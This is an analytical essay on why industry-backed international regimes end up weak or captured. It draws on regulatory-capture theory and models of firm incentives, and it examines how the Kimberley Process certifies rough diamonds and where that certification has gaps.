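# Industry-backed international regimes that ended up weak or captured

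## What it means for an industry-backed agreement to be weak or captured

Firms sometimes propose, help to write or publicly welcome the international agreements that will govern them. The best-known example is the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough (uncut) diamonds. In 2011 two of the groups closest to it disagreed about whether it worked. Global Witness, a London campaign group that had helped to found the scheme, left on 5 December, saying in its exit statement that the scheme had "failed three tests", in Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, called the Process "a cynical corporate accreditation scheme" in Agence France-Presse's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, replied that the scheme "is effective and does have teeth", in a press release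 that Hawk (2011) reprinted the next day in *WDC's Thoughts On Global Witness' Decision To Leave KP*.

The Kimberley Process started work in 2003. Each member government passes a law and sets up import and export controls to keep conflict diamonds out of the legal trade. The scheme defines these as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Governments decide by consensus, so any participant can veto a proposal. Firms and campaign groups attend as observers. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The European Union and its members count as one participant.

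Part of the quarrel in 2011 was about how to judge the scheme. Deutsche Welle's *Protest against blood diamonds* (2011) quotes Chaim Even-Zohar, a diamond industry analyst, as saying that the scheme "does what it's supposed to do", since its mandate covers only rebels. Alan Martin of Partnership Africa Canada, another founding group, replied in effect that the mandate was the problem, because soldiers and police now committed much of the violence. Both men could be right, because a scheme can follow its rules even if those rules leave out most of what the public expects of it.

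### Strictness and checking

An international regime is a set of rules that applies across borders, with bodies to run them, whether or not it is based on a treaty. It is industry-backed if the main firms it would govern proposed it, co-wrote it or publicly welcomed it. This broad definition covers both a friendly press release and a trade association's draft text, though the draft gives firms far more influence over the result.

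Strictness is how far a rule makes firms depart from what they would have done without it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's "depth of cooperation" in a similar way, as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who had concluded that enforcement matters little. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few wrong notes at fifteen of the district's concerts, and few at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their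 treaties, so a clean record of compliance may only mean that the treaty was easy to keep.

A model of tariff cuts shows why strict rules need enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each gains from the deal but would gain more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side answers cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of ending cooperation for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a regime with no means of punishing anyone can probably sustain only mild rules.

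An agreement's strictness is hard to measure because nobody can observe what firms would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, the state of affairs at signing or the trend before it. A pledge to cut emissions by 2 per cent a year looks like progress against the level at signing, but it requires no change from an industry whose emissions were already falling by 3 per cent a year.

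Whether anyone follows a strict rule depends on who checks. Under self-certification, a firm or government vouches for its own compliance without an independent check. Independent verification means checking by a body that the checked party can neither control nor silence. An outside auditor does not meet that standard if the firm can keep the report from being published. When Global Witness left the Kimberley Process, it called for laws that would come close to this standard by requiring diamond companies to undergo independent third-party audits and publish information regularly.

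### Three ways to fail

A regime is weak if its rules ask for so little that members can comply without changing anything. It is also weak if its rules are sound but nobody applies them, either because inspectors never come or because they report breaches and no penalty follows. Fixing one of these faults does not make up for the other. *The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2020) makes this point about the seals that mark products as environmentally friendly. Good monitoring cannot make up for a slack standard, and without monitoring, products can carry a label without meeting its standard, however demanding it is.

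A regime is captured, as opposed to merely weak, when its rules or decisions serve the governed firms at the expense of its stated purpose. Such rules can be strict. Between 1938 and 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, did not let a single new trunk airline start up, and this protected the existing airlines from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish this older kind of capture, which keeps rivals out, from what they call corrosive capture, in which organised firms get the rules or their enforcement weakened. Corrosive capture produces a weak regime, but regimes also become weak without any influence from firms, because inspectors lack money or governments lose interest. The remedy depends on the cause. A bigger budget may fix poor enforcement, but it does not help when the rules require nothing, and in a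 captured regime it may only make the regulator more effective at serving the firms.

Governments can capture a regime too. Carpenter and Moss note that other interests, such as labour unions, could take the place of "industry" in their definition. In an international regime the member states are the obvious candidates, since many of them own, tax or shelter the business in question. Global Witness reported that some of the companies with concessions in Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields had ties to senior figures in the ruling party, while Zimbabwe's government was a participant in the Kimberley Process. At the scheme's meeting of November and December 2026, Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the industry's World Diamond Council, publicly pressed for a broader definition of conflict diamonds, but the governments again failed to agree on one, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree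 on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. The industry risks little by making such an appeal if some government is likely to veto the change anyway, so the episode is better evidence about the governments than about the firms.

### Stigler's theory and the trouble with proving it

Most modern discussion of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, though he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*. Economists at the time tended to assume that regulation existed to protect the public, and they criticised regulators who favoured firms. Stigler thought this criticism was beside the point. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is acquired by an industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

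Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product (and promote the goods that sell alongside it), and fix prices. Subsidies are the most obvious of these but often the least attractive, because newcomers arrive to share the money. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports. By his figures, it cost American consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well if it could have kept newcomers from sharing the money.

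Voters put up with oil quotas because each of them loses very little. Learning about the quotas takes time, and no single voter can change them. Oil companies have much more at stake and can pay for campaigns. A politician who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent, while the public that benefits barely notices. But Stigler wrote that the theory "does not mean that every large industry can get what it wants".

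He was writing about elections and legislatures, which international regimes don't have. The imbalance between a few firms with a lot at stake and a large public with little probably exists in international regimes too, and may well be worse, since fewer outsiders follow a technical negotiation abroad than a bill at home. Scholars still apply the argument to new industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) uses it to predict that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the technology rules meant to constrain them.

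Stigler's evidence was thinner than his theory. His best case was the limits that American states set on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks competed less with trains. In Texas and Louisiana a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds, and a truck serving only one could carry 14,000. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for that. (The losers here were the truckers, the very people under regulation. "Industry" is seldom a single party, and a rule that some firms welcome may be aimed at others.)

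But concern for safety could also explain the pattern across all the states. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that thinly populated states have longer rail journeys and also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have set much the same limits.

An outcome that firms like may also be good policy. Drug regulators make companies show that a new medicine is safe and that it works. This benefits patients, but it also benefits large, established drug companies, which can bear the cost more easily than small rivals can. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes this trade-off in an account of later thinking on Stigler. Any rule benefits someone, so the fact that an industry gained from a rule does not by itself show capture.

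Carpenter and Moss therefore require three things, beyond showing who benefited, before they call something capture: an account of the public interest specific enough for critics to disprove, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. In their view, even the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the nearest American case, does not quite meet this standard. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, and it presumably misses more where negotiators meet in private.

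Each step also requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* gives the example of an industry that lobbies a regulator to adopt rules that cost it billions of dollars instead of the tens of billions first proposed. The industry is better off than under the first proposal but worse off than with no rules. Whether the public has lost depends on whether the first proposal was good.

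One way to avoid the argument over the public interest is to judge a rule by its own declared aim. Carpenter suggests this in ProMarket for American law, using the purpose of the statute, and the definition of a captured regime given above likewise uses the regime's stated purpose. This test is less reliable for industry-backed regimes, because firms that helped to write the agreement may also have helped to write its purpose, and a narrow purpose is easy to serve. Even-Zohar's defence of the Kimberley Process is valid within its limits, but it doesn't explain how the definition of conflict diamonds came to cover only rebels, or who wanted it that way.

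### Three claims to test

Suspicion of industry-backed agreements can rest on any of three claims:

- industry-backed regimes tend to be weaker than other regimes;
- industry support makes them weaker;
- industry support is a useful warning sign for an outsider who has to judge a new agreement.

People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

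Showing that industry-backed regimes tend to be weaker requires a comparison, not just a list of notorious failures, because regimes that firms ignored or fought may have failed just as often. Darnall and colleagues compared the rules of 189 ecolabels from a worldwide directory on three points: the environmental standard, the monitoring, and what a firm must do when its product falls short. Labels run by industry associations had the weakest rules and labels run by independent bodies the strongest, with government labels in between, though closer to the industry's. This is good evidence for the claim, but it has limits. The directory got its information from the labels' managers, and it records written rules, which may differ from practice. Running a label is also a much closer involvement than welcoming one. For international regimes, the claim would be in doubt if those with industry backing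 turned out to be as strict and as well enforced as those that firms had opposed.

It is harder to establish that industry support *causes* the weakness, because firms may back agreements that were going to be mild anyway. The strongest evidence would be documents showing that an early draft contained a demanding clause, firms objected to it, and the final text omitted it. It would count against the claim if firms gave their support only after governments had settled the text, or if governments proposed the weakest clauses. The effect of industry support also depends on what would have happened without it. If it replaced a strict law that was about to pass, the public was worse off. If there would otherwise have been no agreement, a mild one with industry support may be a gain, and the claim then fails even though the regime is weak.

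Industry support can be a useful warning sign of a weak agreement even if it doesn't cause the weakness, provided that firms back weak agreements more readily than strict ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all proposed agreements are weak, and that firms back 80 per cent of the weak ones and 40 per cent of the strict ones. Then two in three of the agreements with industry support are weak, against one in four of the rest. If firms instead back 80 per cent of both kinds, half of the agreements are weak with or without industry support, and an outsider learns nothing from it. To judge whether support is informative, an outsider therefore needs to know whether firms have opposed strict agreements in the past or praised every proposal.

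The sign also has to add something to what an outsider can find out directly. Darnall and colleagues think the sponsor's name on a label helps shoppers because they can hardly look up the rules behind it in a shop. A government considering a draft agreement can read the rules itself, but the text won't show how firmly anyone will enforce them. Knowing who supports the agreement, and why, might still help the government judge that.

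## Why firms welcome international rules

Economists and political scientists have proposed four main reasons why a firm might welcome a rule that restricts it. The rule may prevent a harsher law, protect a reputation that the firm shares with its competitors, cost those competitors more than it costs the firm, or replace many national rules with one. Several reasons can apply at once, but they lead to different expectations about how strict the rule will be.

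### Heading off a harsher law

Pre-emption means offering a mild rule to head off a harsher one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why it can work. Organising and lobbying for a law against pollution is costly, so consumers will do it only if they stand to gain more than they spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law is worth 50 to them and a campaign would cost 30. If the firms do nothing, the campaign goes ahead. If the firms make a voluntary cut worth 25 to consumers, a law would add only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns for it.

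How much the firms must offer depends on how easily their opponents can organise. If the campaign cost 10, the firms would have to offer about 40. If it cost 60, they would not have to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when membership rose. The firms seem to have responded to outside pressure, but not necessarily to the threat of regulation, because people who join such groups may also put pressure on a firm as its customers or neighbours.

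Firms face little pressure to join some voluntary agreements. Governments sometimes offer modest technical help and good publicity to firms that meet environmental goals. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that these schemes may be weak tools, which governments fall back on when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. In that case, firms no longer face the threat of a tax when they sign, so they have little reason to accept a demanding goal. Earlier researchers had treated the schemes as a cheap way to replace a threatened law.

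Because no legislature can pass a law for the whole world, the threat behind an international agreement usually comes from a government with a large market or from customers.

### A shared reputation

People outside an industry often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm damages the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research on car recalls in which General Motors lost more share value after a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling firm did. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's safety institute described each plant operator as "a hostage of each other licensee".

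Barnett and King measured this effect in the American chemical industry. For 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, they tracked how the share prices of other firms, in a sample of 735, moved over the following five days. In the early 1980s an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Over the next five years the loss from an average accident rose to about 1.1 per cent. The industry then adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, and the loss became negligible. Barnett and King found no significant evidence that memories of Bhopal had simply faded.

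The code seems to have worked mainly by reassuring people. Firms gave thousands of plant tours, and their trade association spent millions on advertising. Under the code, accidents at member firms did less harm to the rest of the industry than before, even though earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms.

Concern for reputation leads to strict rules only if outsiders can check what firms do. If they can't, publicity may be enough to protect a firm's reputation. Shoppers can't see where a diamond came from, for example, which was a problem for traders who feared a boycott. Firms may also be tempted to let others pay for good behaviour. In the chemical industry, joining the industry's scheme gave a firm no extra protection against the effects of accidents elsewhere.

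### Costs that fall on rivals

A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm could try to drive the others out by selling at a loss, but it could only hope to recover the money later. If it raises their costs instead, the small firms produce less, the price goes up, and the dominant firm earns more immediately, even if none of them closes. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

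The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does. Suppose a standard adds $1 to that firm's cost per unit and $4 to the small firms' cost of making one more unit. If the price rises by half of the small firms' increase, the dominant firm pays $1 more per unit and charges $2 more. The price rises most when buyers have no good alternative, and it can't rise at all if they would all switch to another product at the slightest increase. In an industry that is hard to enter, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can sometimes raise the whole industry's profits, so even unanimous support does not show that a rule is cheap to follow.

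Rules that firms want are easier to pass if they also have high-minded supporters. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, uses the example of American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s, he expected industry to side with him against costly rules. He was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would get some of those rules removed.

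Yandle later added, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), that bootleggers care most about a rule's details. They want legal liquor shops to close on Sundays but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking. One of his examples is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install costly scrubbers to clean its exhaust, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the rule, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, but it did not benefit producers of cleaner western coal.

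Yandle saw the same pattern in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. In 1998, Shell left an industry group that opposed the protocol. Around that time, the chairman of one of its parent companies spoke of promoting gas in coal-rich countries such as India and China. Burning gas releases less carbon than burning coal, so a limit on carbon would help Shell sell gas. Friends of the Earth credited its own campaigning for Shell's departure from the group, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

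Firms may support very strict rules if the burden falls mainly on others. But a strict rule can still do little for its stated purpose. For example, requiring a scrubber on a power station that burns clean coal is expensive and removes little pollution. Finding a "bootlegger", Yandle's term for a group that supports a rule for private gain, does not prove capture, since *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of his theory, calls the phenomenon universal.

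### One rule in place of many

A company that sells in thirty countries may have to design, test and label its product in thirty ways. *A Public Role for the Private Sector* describes how industry associations have long written international standards to make trade easier, and a single set of government rules can have the same effect. According to Yandle, American environmental groups have had a similar reason to prefer federal laws, because it is easier to lobby one legislature than fifty state legislatures.

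Firms that want a single rule can still disagree about how strict it should be, because each would rather that the others did the adjusting. An exporter that already meets the strictest national rule loses nothing when other countries adopt it, and may gain if its rivals have to catch up. A firm that sells mostly in countries with lax rules will want a single lax one. Yandle recounts that in the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to have the same dimensions as London's cloth.

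### A simple model of acceptance

A short formula can combine these motives. Let *s* be the strictness of a proposed agreement and *C(s)* the firm's cost of complying with it. Let *L* be the strictness of the law that the firm fears, *p* the chance of that law if there is no agreement, and *V* the value to the firm of a better reputation. The firm accepts the agreement if

*C(s) ≤ pC(L) + V*

The right-hand side is what the firm loses, on average, by refusing. The firm risks the cost of the law and misses the gain in reputation.

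As an illustration, let each unit of strictness cost the firm 1, so that *C(s) = s*, and let *L* = 100 and *V* = 5. If the law has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the strictest agreement the firm will accept is 10 + 5 = 15. If the chance is 70 per cent, the limit rises to 75. Negotiators may well settle for a less strict agreement.

The formula assumes that the agreement removes the threat entirely. If it only cuts the chance of the law from 70 to 30 per cent, and the law would replace the agreement if it passed, the limit falls from 75 to about 64, because the firm is paying for protection that might fail. Replacing many rules with one adds a saving to the right-hand side. If that saving is worth 10, the original limits rise to 25 and 85.

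Rivals' costs can change the result much more. Let *R(s)* be the extra profit that the firm makes because the agreement burdens its competitors. The condition becomes

*C(s) ≤ pC(L) + V + R(s)*

Suppose the firm earns back 0.5 at its rivals' expense for every 1 it spends on compliance. Each unit of strictness then has a net cost of only 0.5, and with a 10 per cent threat, the limit on how strict a rule the firm will accept doubles from 15 to 30. If it earns back 0.8, the limit is 75, the same as under a 70 per cent threat with no gain from rivals. If it earns back more than it spends, there is no limit, and the firm will ask for stricter rules. DuPont may have supported limits on ozone-destroying chemicals partly for this reason.

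These figures assume that the feared law would give the firm no such advantage. If the law would burden rivals in the same proportion, the firm has less to fear from it, and its limit drops from 30 to 20. For the rivals, the extra term is negative. A competitor that loses a further 0.5 for every 1 it spends will accept no more than 10, so one firm could praise a draft with a strictness of 20 while another opposes it.

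### Why high compliance may show little

Downs and colleagues directed their orchestra comparison, and its warning about clean compliance records, at scholars they call the managerial school. Those scholars blame most treaty breaches on vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, and unexpected social or economic change. They recommend better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about who is complying.

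Downs and colleagues looked for treaties that demanded a lot, provided for little enforcement and worked anyway, but found few. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons, roughly in line with both sides' plans. Cheating was widespread under the far more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

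Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international regime limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments agreed instead to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but nearly every owner who had to install them did so. The managerial school credits openness, since inspecting a tank is easier than catching a ship discharging oil at night. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. The new rule probably needed both inspection, to give ports evidence of violations, and the threat of detention, to give owners a reason to comply.

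The same caution applies to agreements that firms have endorsed. In the model, a firm that faces a 10 per cent threat accepts a rule of no more than 15 and gains little by breaking it. A firm that has accepted a rule of 75 could save five times as much by cheating. The stricter agreement may therefore have worse compliance and still achieve more. If a third of firms ignored a rule of 75 completely and the rest obeyed it, the average would be 50, compared with at most 15 if every firm obeyed the weaker rule.

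### Whether shallow agreements can deepen

A mild agreement may be worth having if it becomes stricter later. The managerial school expects this to happen largely through persuasion, as members meet, share information and help those who fall behind. *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, an analysis of more than 200 global environmental treaties, gives this view some support. Specific obligations discouraged countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Negotiators might therefore be able to include inspections from the start and tighten the obligations once countries have joined.

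Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, also accept that agreements can grow. They favour "sequential construction", in which the members that want the most cooperation set up the regime and others join later. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements, and concluded that it greatly eases the usual trade-off between a large membership and demanding rules. An agreement that needs the whole industry's approval is likely to begin differently, with everyone signing a mild text in the hope of improving it later.

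World trade rules became stricter after starting with a wide membership, but enforcement also became stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues argued in their earlier article that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this change.

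They also conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Judging by the model, technology may have to improve a great deal before it has this effect. If the cost of compliance halves, the limit under a 10 per cent threat rises only from 15 to 20, because the law that firms fear would also cost less to comply with. If the cost falls by nine tenths, the limit rises to 60, because even a small gain in reputation then outweighs the cost of a strict rule.

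An agreement is hardest to strengthen when firms accepted it to pre-empt a law. If it persuades legislators and campaigners that no law is needed, the threat fades, and firms lose their main reason to accept anything stricter. A firm that would have agreed to 75 when a law was 70 per cent likely will agree to only 15 once the likelihood has fallen to 10 per cent. Under a consensus rule, the firm can block stricter terms by persuading a single government to object.

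In the model, the threat of a law has the most effect on how strict a rule a firm will accept, as long as the gains from reputation and from rivals' costs are modest. Raising the chance of the law from 10 to 70 per cent raises the highest cost the firm will accept by 60, whereas doubling the reputational gain raises it by only 5. How warmly a firm endorses a rule depends more on how good a bargain it got. Under a 70 per cent threat, refusal costs the firm 70 on average. If negotiators offer a rule that costs 20, the firm pays 15 after the reputational gain, comes out 55 ahead and has every reason to praise the deal. If they hold out for 75, it only breaks even and may sign with a complaint, although this rule is almost four times as strict. An agreement's strictness should therefore track the outside threat rather than how warmly firms endorse it.

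## What a Kimberley certificate covers and who checks it

A Kimberley certificate is a government document that accompanies rough diamonds across a border. Customs officers can check the document, the seals and the weight of the stones, but they can't tell by looking where the stones in a mixed parcel came from. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on the controls behind it, and the negotiators left many of those to individual governments and the diamond trade.

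### From a campaign to a certificate

In July 1998 the United Nations imposed sanctions on diamonds from UNITA, a rebel movement that controlled nearly 70 per cent of Angola's diamond mines. That December Global Witness published *A Rough Trade*, which documented large-scale violations of the sanctions. It implicated Belgium, whose city of Antwerp is the centre of the diamond trade, and De Beers, a South African company that had controlled up to 80 per cent of the market for much of the century. Bieri (2009), in *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade*, follows events from this report to the Kimberley Process, using more than 20 interviews with campaigners, officials and people in the industry.

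In late 1999 Global Witness and three partner organisations began a campaign aimed at shoppers. They did not call for a boycott, which would have hurt peaceful producers such as Botswana and South Africa. But the campaign's images of amputation and murder could have started one anyway, and industry officials told Bieri they feared a repeat of the successful campaign against fur. In January 2000 Partnership Africa Canada published evidence that diamonds were also funding the civil war in Sierra Leone.

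South Africa, Botswana and Namibia called a meeting in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 because the peaceful producers shared a reputation with the rebels. Firms, campaigners and the main trading countries took part. In July the industry founded the World Diamond Council. De Beers was willing to negotiate early, which made it much easier to bring in thousands of small family businesses. In December the UN General Assembly asked for detailed proposals for a "simple and workable" certification scheme.

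By early 2001 the negotiators had settled the main points. Joining would be voluntary, each country would run its own controls to a common minimum standard, and a certificate would travel with every shipment. They hoped to finish by October 2001 but took a year longer. Campaigners complained publicly about the delay, and a study that Bieri quotes describes them and the firms as "united in their frustration" with the governments. Ministers launched the scheme at Interlaken, in Switzerland, on 5 November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003.

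The firms supported border certificates and offered a separate system for trade between border crossings. Sellers would guarantee on every invoice that their stones were conflict-free, independent auditors would check the records, and trade bodies would punish cheats. The industry's representatives proposed this system, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which put the Kimberley rules into European law.

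Under the offer, firms could choose whether to join and the industry would police itself, with no compulsory outside supervision of deals within each country. Such supervision would probably have changed the trade more than border paperwork did. Yager (2002), in *International Trade*, reported that diamond firms sometimes made deals on a handshake, with few documents, and did not share trade information freely.

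Yager was testifying to a United States Senate subcommittee for the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. The office had compared a November 2001 draft with the standard tests auditors apply to an organisation's internal controls. It found that the negotiators had not formally assessed where conflict stones were most likely to enter the trade. Industry experts considered the stage between the mine and the first export especially risky, yet the draft contained only recommendations for it. Dealers could also pass off conflict stones as old stock, and nobody had proposed a way to monitor the industry's warranties.

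Yager warned that the scheme might provide "the appearance of control" while conflict diamonds continued to enter the legal trade. Governments were responsible for some of the gaps, because they had great difficulty agreeing to monitor one another and some raised concerns about sovereignty. The text that ministers adopted nine months later still recommended controls at the mine without requiring them, and it allowed inspections of a country only with its consent.

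### Rebels only, rough stones only

The adopted text, which the Council of the European Union annexed to its regulation, defines conflict diamonds by reference to rebel movements "or their allies" and to UN Security Council resolutions. At the time, the UN had sanctions on diamonds from UNITA, the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, and Liberia, whose leader, Charles Taylor, armed the Front. "Allies" could therefore include a government, but only one that helped another country's rebels.

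The restriction to rebels came from governments, through the UN. The General Assembly already defined conflict diamonds this way when it asked for a scheme. Governments had an interest in a definition that left out their own armies, and the scheme's preamble calls for full respect for state sovereignty. Campaigners had also concentrated on rebels in their first reports. Bieri's history does not attribute the restriction to the diamond firms, although it suited them, since a wider definition would have put more of their supply at risk. The restriction became much more controversial after soldiers killed miners in Zimbabwe's Marange fields in 2008.

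The General Assembly's request likewise concerned only rough diamonds. One practical reason for this limit was that cutting and polishing remove any mark that could identify a stone. The industry also meant its own warranties to cover polished diamonds and jewellery instead. Whether or not firms pressed for the limit, they gained from it, because jewellers and wholesalers of polished stones need no Kimberley certificate for what they sell. The only promises about the origin of these goods are those that traders make to one another.

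### One parcel from mine to shop

When a parcel of diamonds comes from diggers in a West African riverbed, the producing country's government vouches for the stones, using whatever records its own system supplies. The founding text, reproduced in British legislation as the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), puts the details of these controls in an annex of recommendations. The annex covers licences for mines, diggers and dealers, and five years of sales records.

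Guards can control access to an industrial mine, but diggers work scattered fields that are hard to watch, and the same river may run through both government and rebel territory. A conflict diamond enters the legal trade at this stage if a middleman sells it to a licensed dealer as a local find. Once it is in the dealer's stock, later checks are unlikely to detect it.

The exporter then takes the parcel to a government office, which issues the certificate and sends it with the stones in a tamper-resistant container. The certificate must carry a unique number, the names of the exporter and importer, the weight in carats, the value in dollars and other details listed by the Kimberley Process (2017). If all the stones come from one country, the certificate must name that country, but it need not name the mine or the digger. The office may ask the exporter to declare that the stones are not conflict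 diamonds, though this too is only a recommendation.

A Kimberley certificate must state that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. IMPACT (2018), formerly Partnership Africa Canada, describes the certificate less cautiously, as a statement that the diamonds are conflict-free. If the producing country's controls are poor, an official can sign the certificate in good faith for a parcel that contains rebel diamonds.

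When the parcel reaches a trading hub such as Antwerp, officials there check the certificate and should confirm to the exporting country that it has arrived. The founding text only recommends that they open the parcel, but European law requires them to open either every container or a selection based on risk. Opening a parcel can expose a false weight or a substitution. Experts may also be able to tell where stones came from if they all came from one place, but not once they have been mixed with others.

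Inside the hub, dealers sort, mix and resell the stones. These sales do not require a certificate, because the stones cross no border. The seller vouches for them on the invoice, usually relying on an earlier seller's word. Stones have many opportunities to be mixed and resold. Yager found that the world's rough diamond exports were worth three times its production, because the same stones crossed borders repeatedly.

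When a dealer exports a parcel of diamonds from several countries, the trading hub's government issues a new certificate for stones of "mixed origin", which need not name any country. In Europe the exporter must show that the stones entered lawfully, but the 2002 regulation lets officials accept a signed declaration as conclusive evidence if the exporter belongs to an approved trade body. Suppose a dealer imports 900 carats legally, buys another 100 from a smuggler and applies to export 1,000. Officials could catch this by comparing the dealer's purchases and sales, but if they accept a declaration instead, the smuggled stones leave with a valid certificate.

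Mixed-origin certificates remain a weak point. Trading hubs can issue them without limit, according to *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, which the Belgian research institute IPIS wrote with IMPACT and other critics of the scheme. The paper adds that members stopped only a handful of shipments from Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic while those countries were under embargo, and that hundreds of thousands of carats got through.

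The parcel next goes to a cutter, most likely in India, which was cutting nine out of ten of the world's rough diamonds when Yager testified. A stone that has only been sawn or split still counts as rough, but a polished one does not, so government certification ends with polishing. A conflict stone cut and polished in its country of origin never needs a certificate.

The jeweller at the end of the supply chain has only the supplier's warranty unless it does its own checks. Some British jewellers surveyed by campaigners did, but the checks varied. Global Witness' *Results of GW and AI UK Survey on Top Retailers’ Policies* (2007) notes that Bulgari had internal audits of its warranties but had not mentioned any third-party audits. Global Witness' *Results of Survey in the United Kingdom* reports that the retail chain F Hinds checked its invoices and had asked for third-party audits, while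 Goldsmiths' letter mentioned neither warranties nor audits.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Members of the scheme may not trade rough diamonds with non-members. Governments can choose whether to join, but under this rule those that stay out lose nearly all their legal buyers and suppliers. By 2006 members accounted for about 99.8 per cent of the world's rough diamond production, according to GAO's *Conflict Diamonds* (2006). Firms must comply because members can prosecute those that break the rules.

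A shipment without a valid certificate can't enter legally, and customs officers can enforce this ban without waiting for an international meeting to agree on a penalty. This resembles the rule that let ports detain oil tankers that lacked the right papers, and it makes the Kimberley Process much stronger than a voluntary code. The ban also worried trade lawyers, since world trade rules generally forbid a country to block imports from particular countries. In early 2002 negotiators were still discussing which exemption might cover it.

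Members can also use the ban to punish one of their own by agreeing to remove it. In July 2004 they expelled the Republic of Congo, which had reported exports far larger than its mines and imports could explain. It could not legally trade rough diamonds with members again until it returned in 2007. The case shows that trade statistics can expose fraud even when nobody can identify the individual stones. Members also suspended Lebanon in 2004.

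Statistics are less useful when little is smuggled or the records are poor. In 2000, before the scheme began, Belgium reported selling $355 million of rough diamonds to the United States, which reported buying $192 million. The ban stops only stones that arrive openly from outside the scheme, so a smuggler can carry diamonds into a member country and sell them as local production. They will then leave with that country's certificate.

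### The industry's own guarantee

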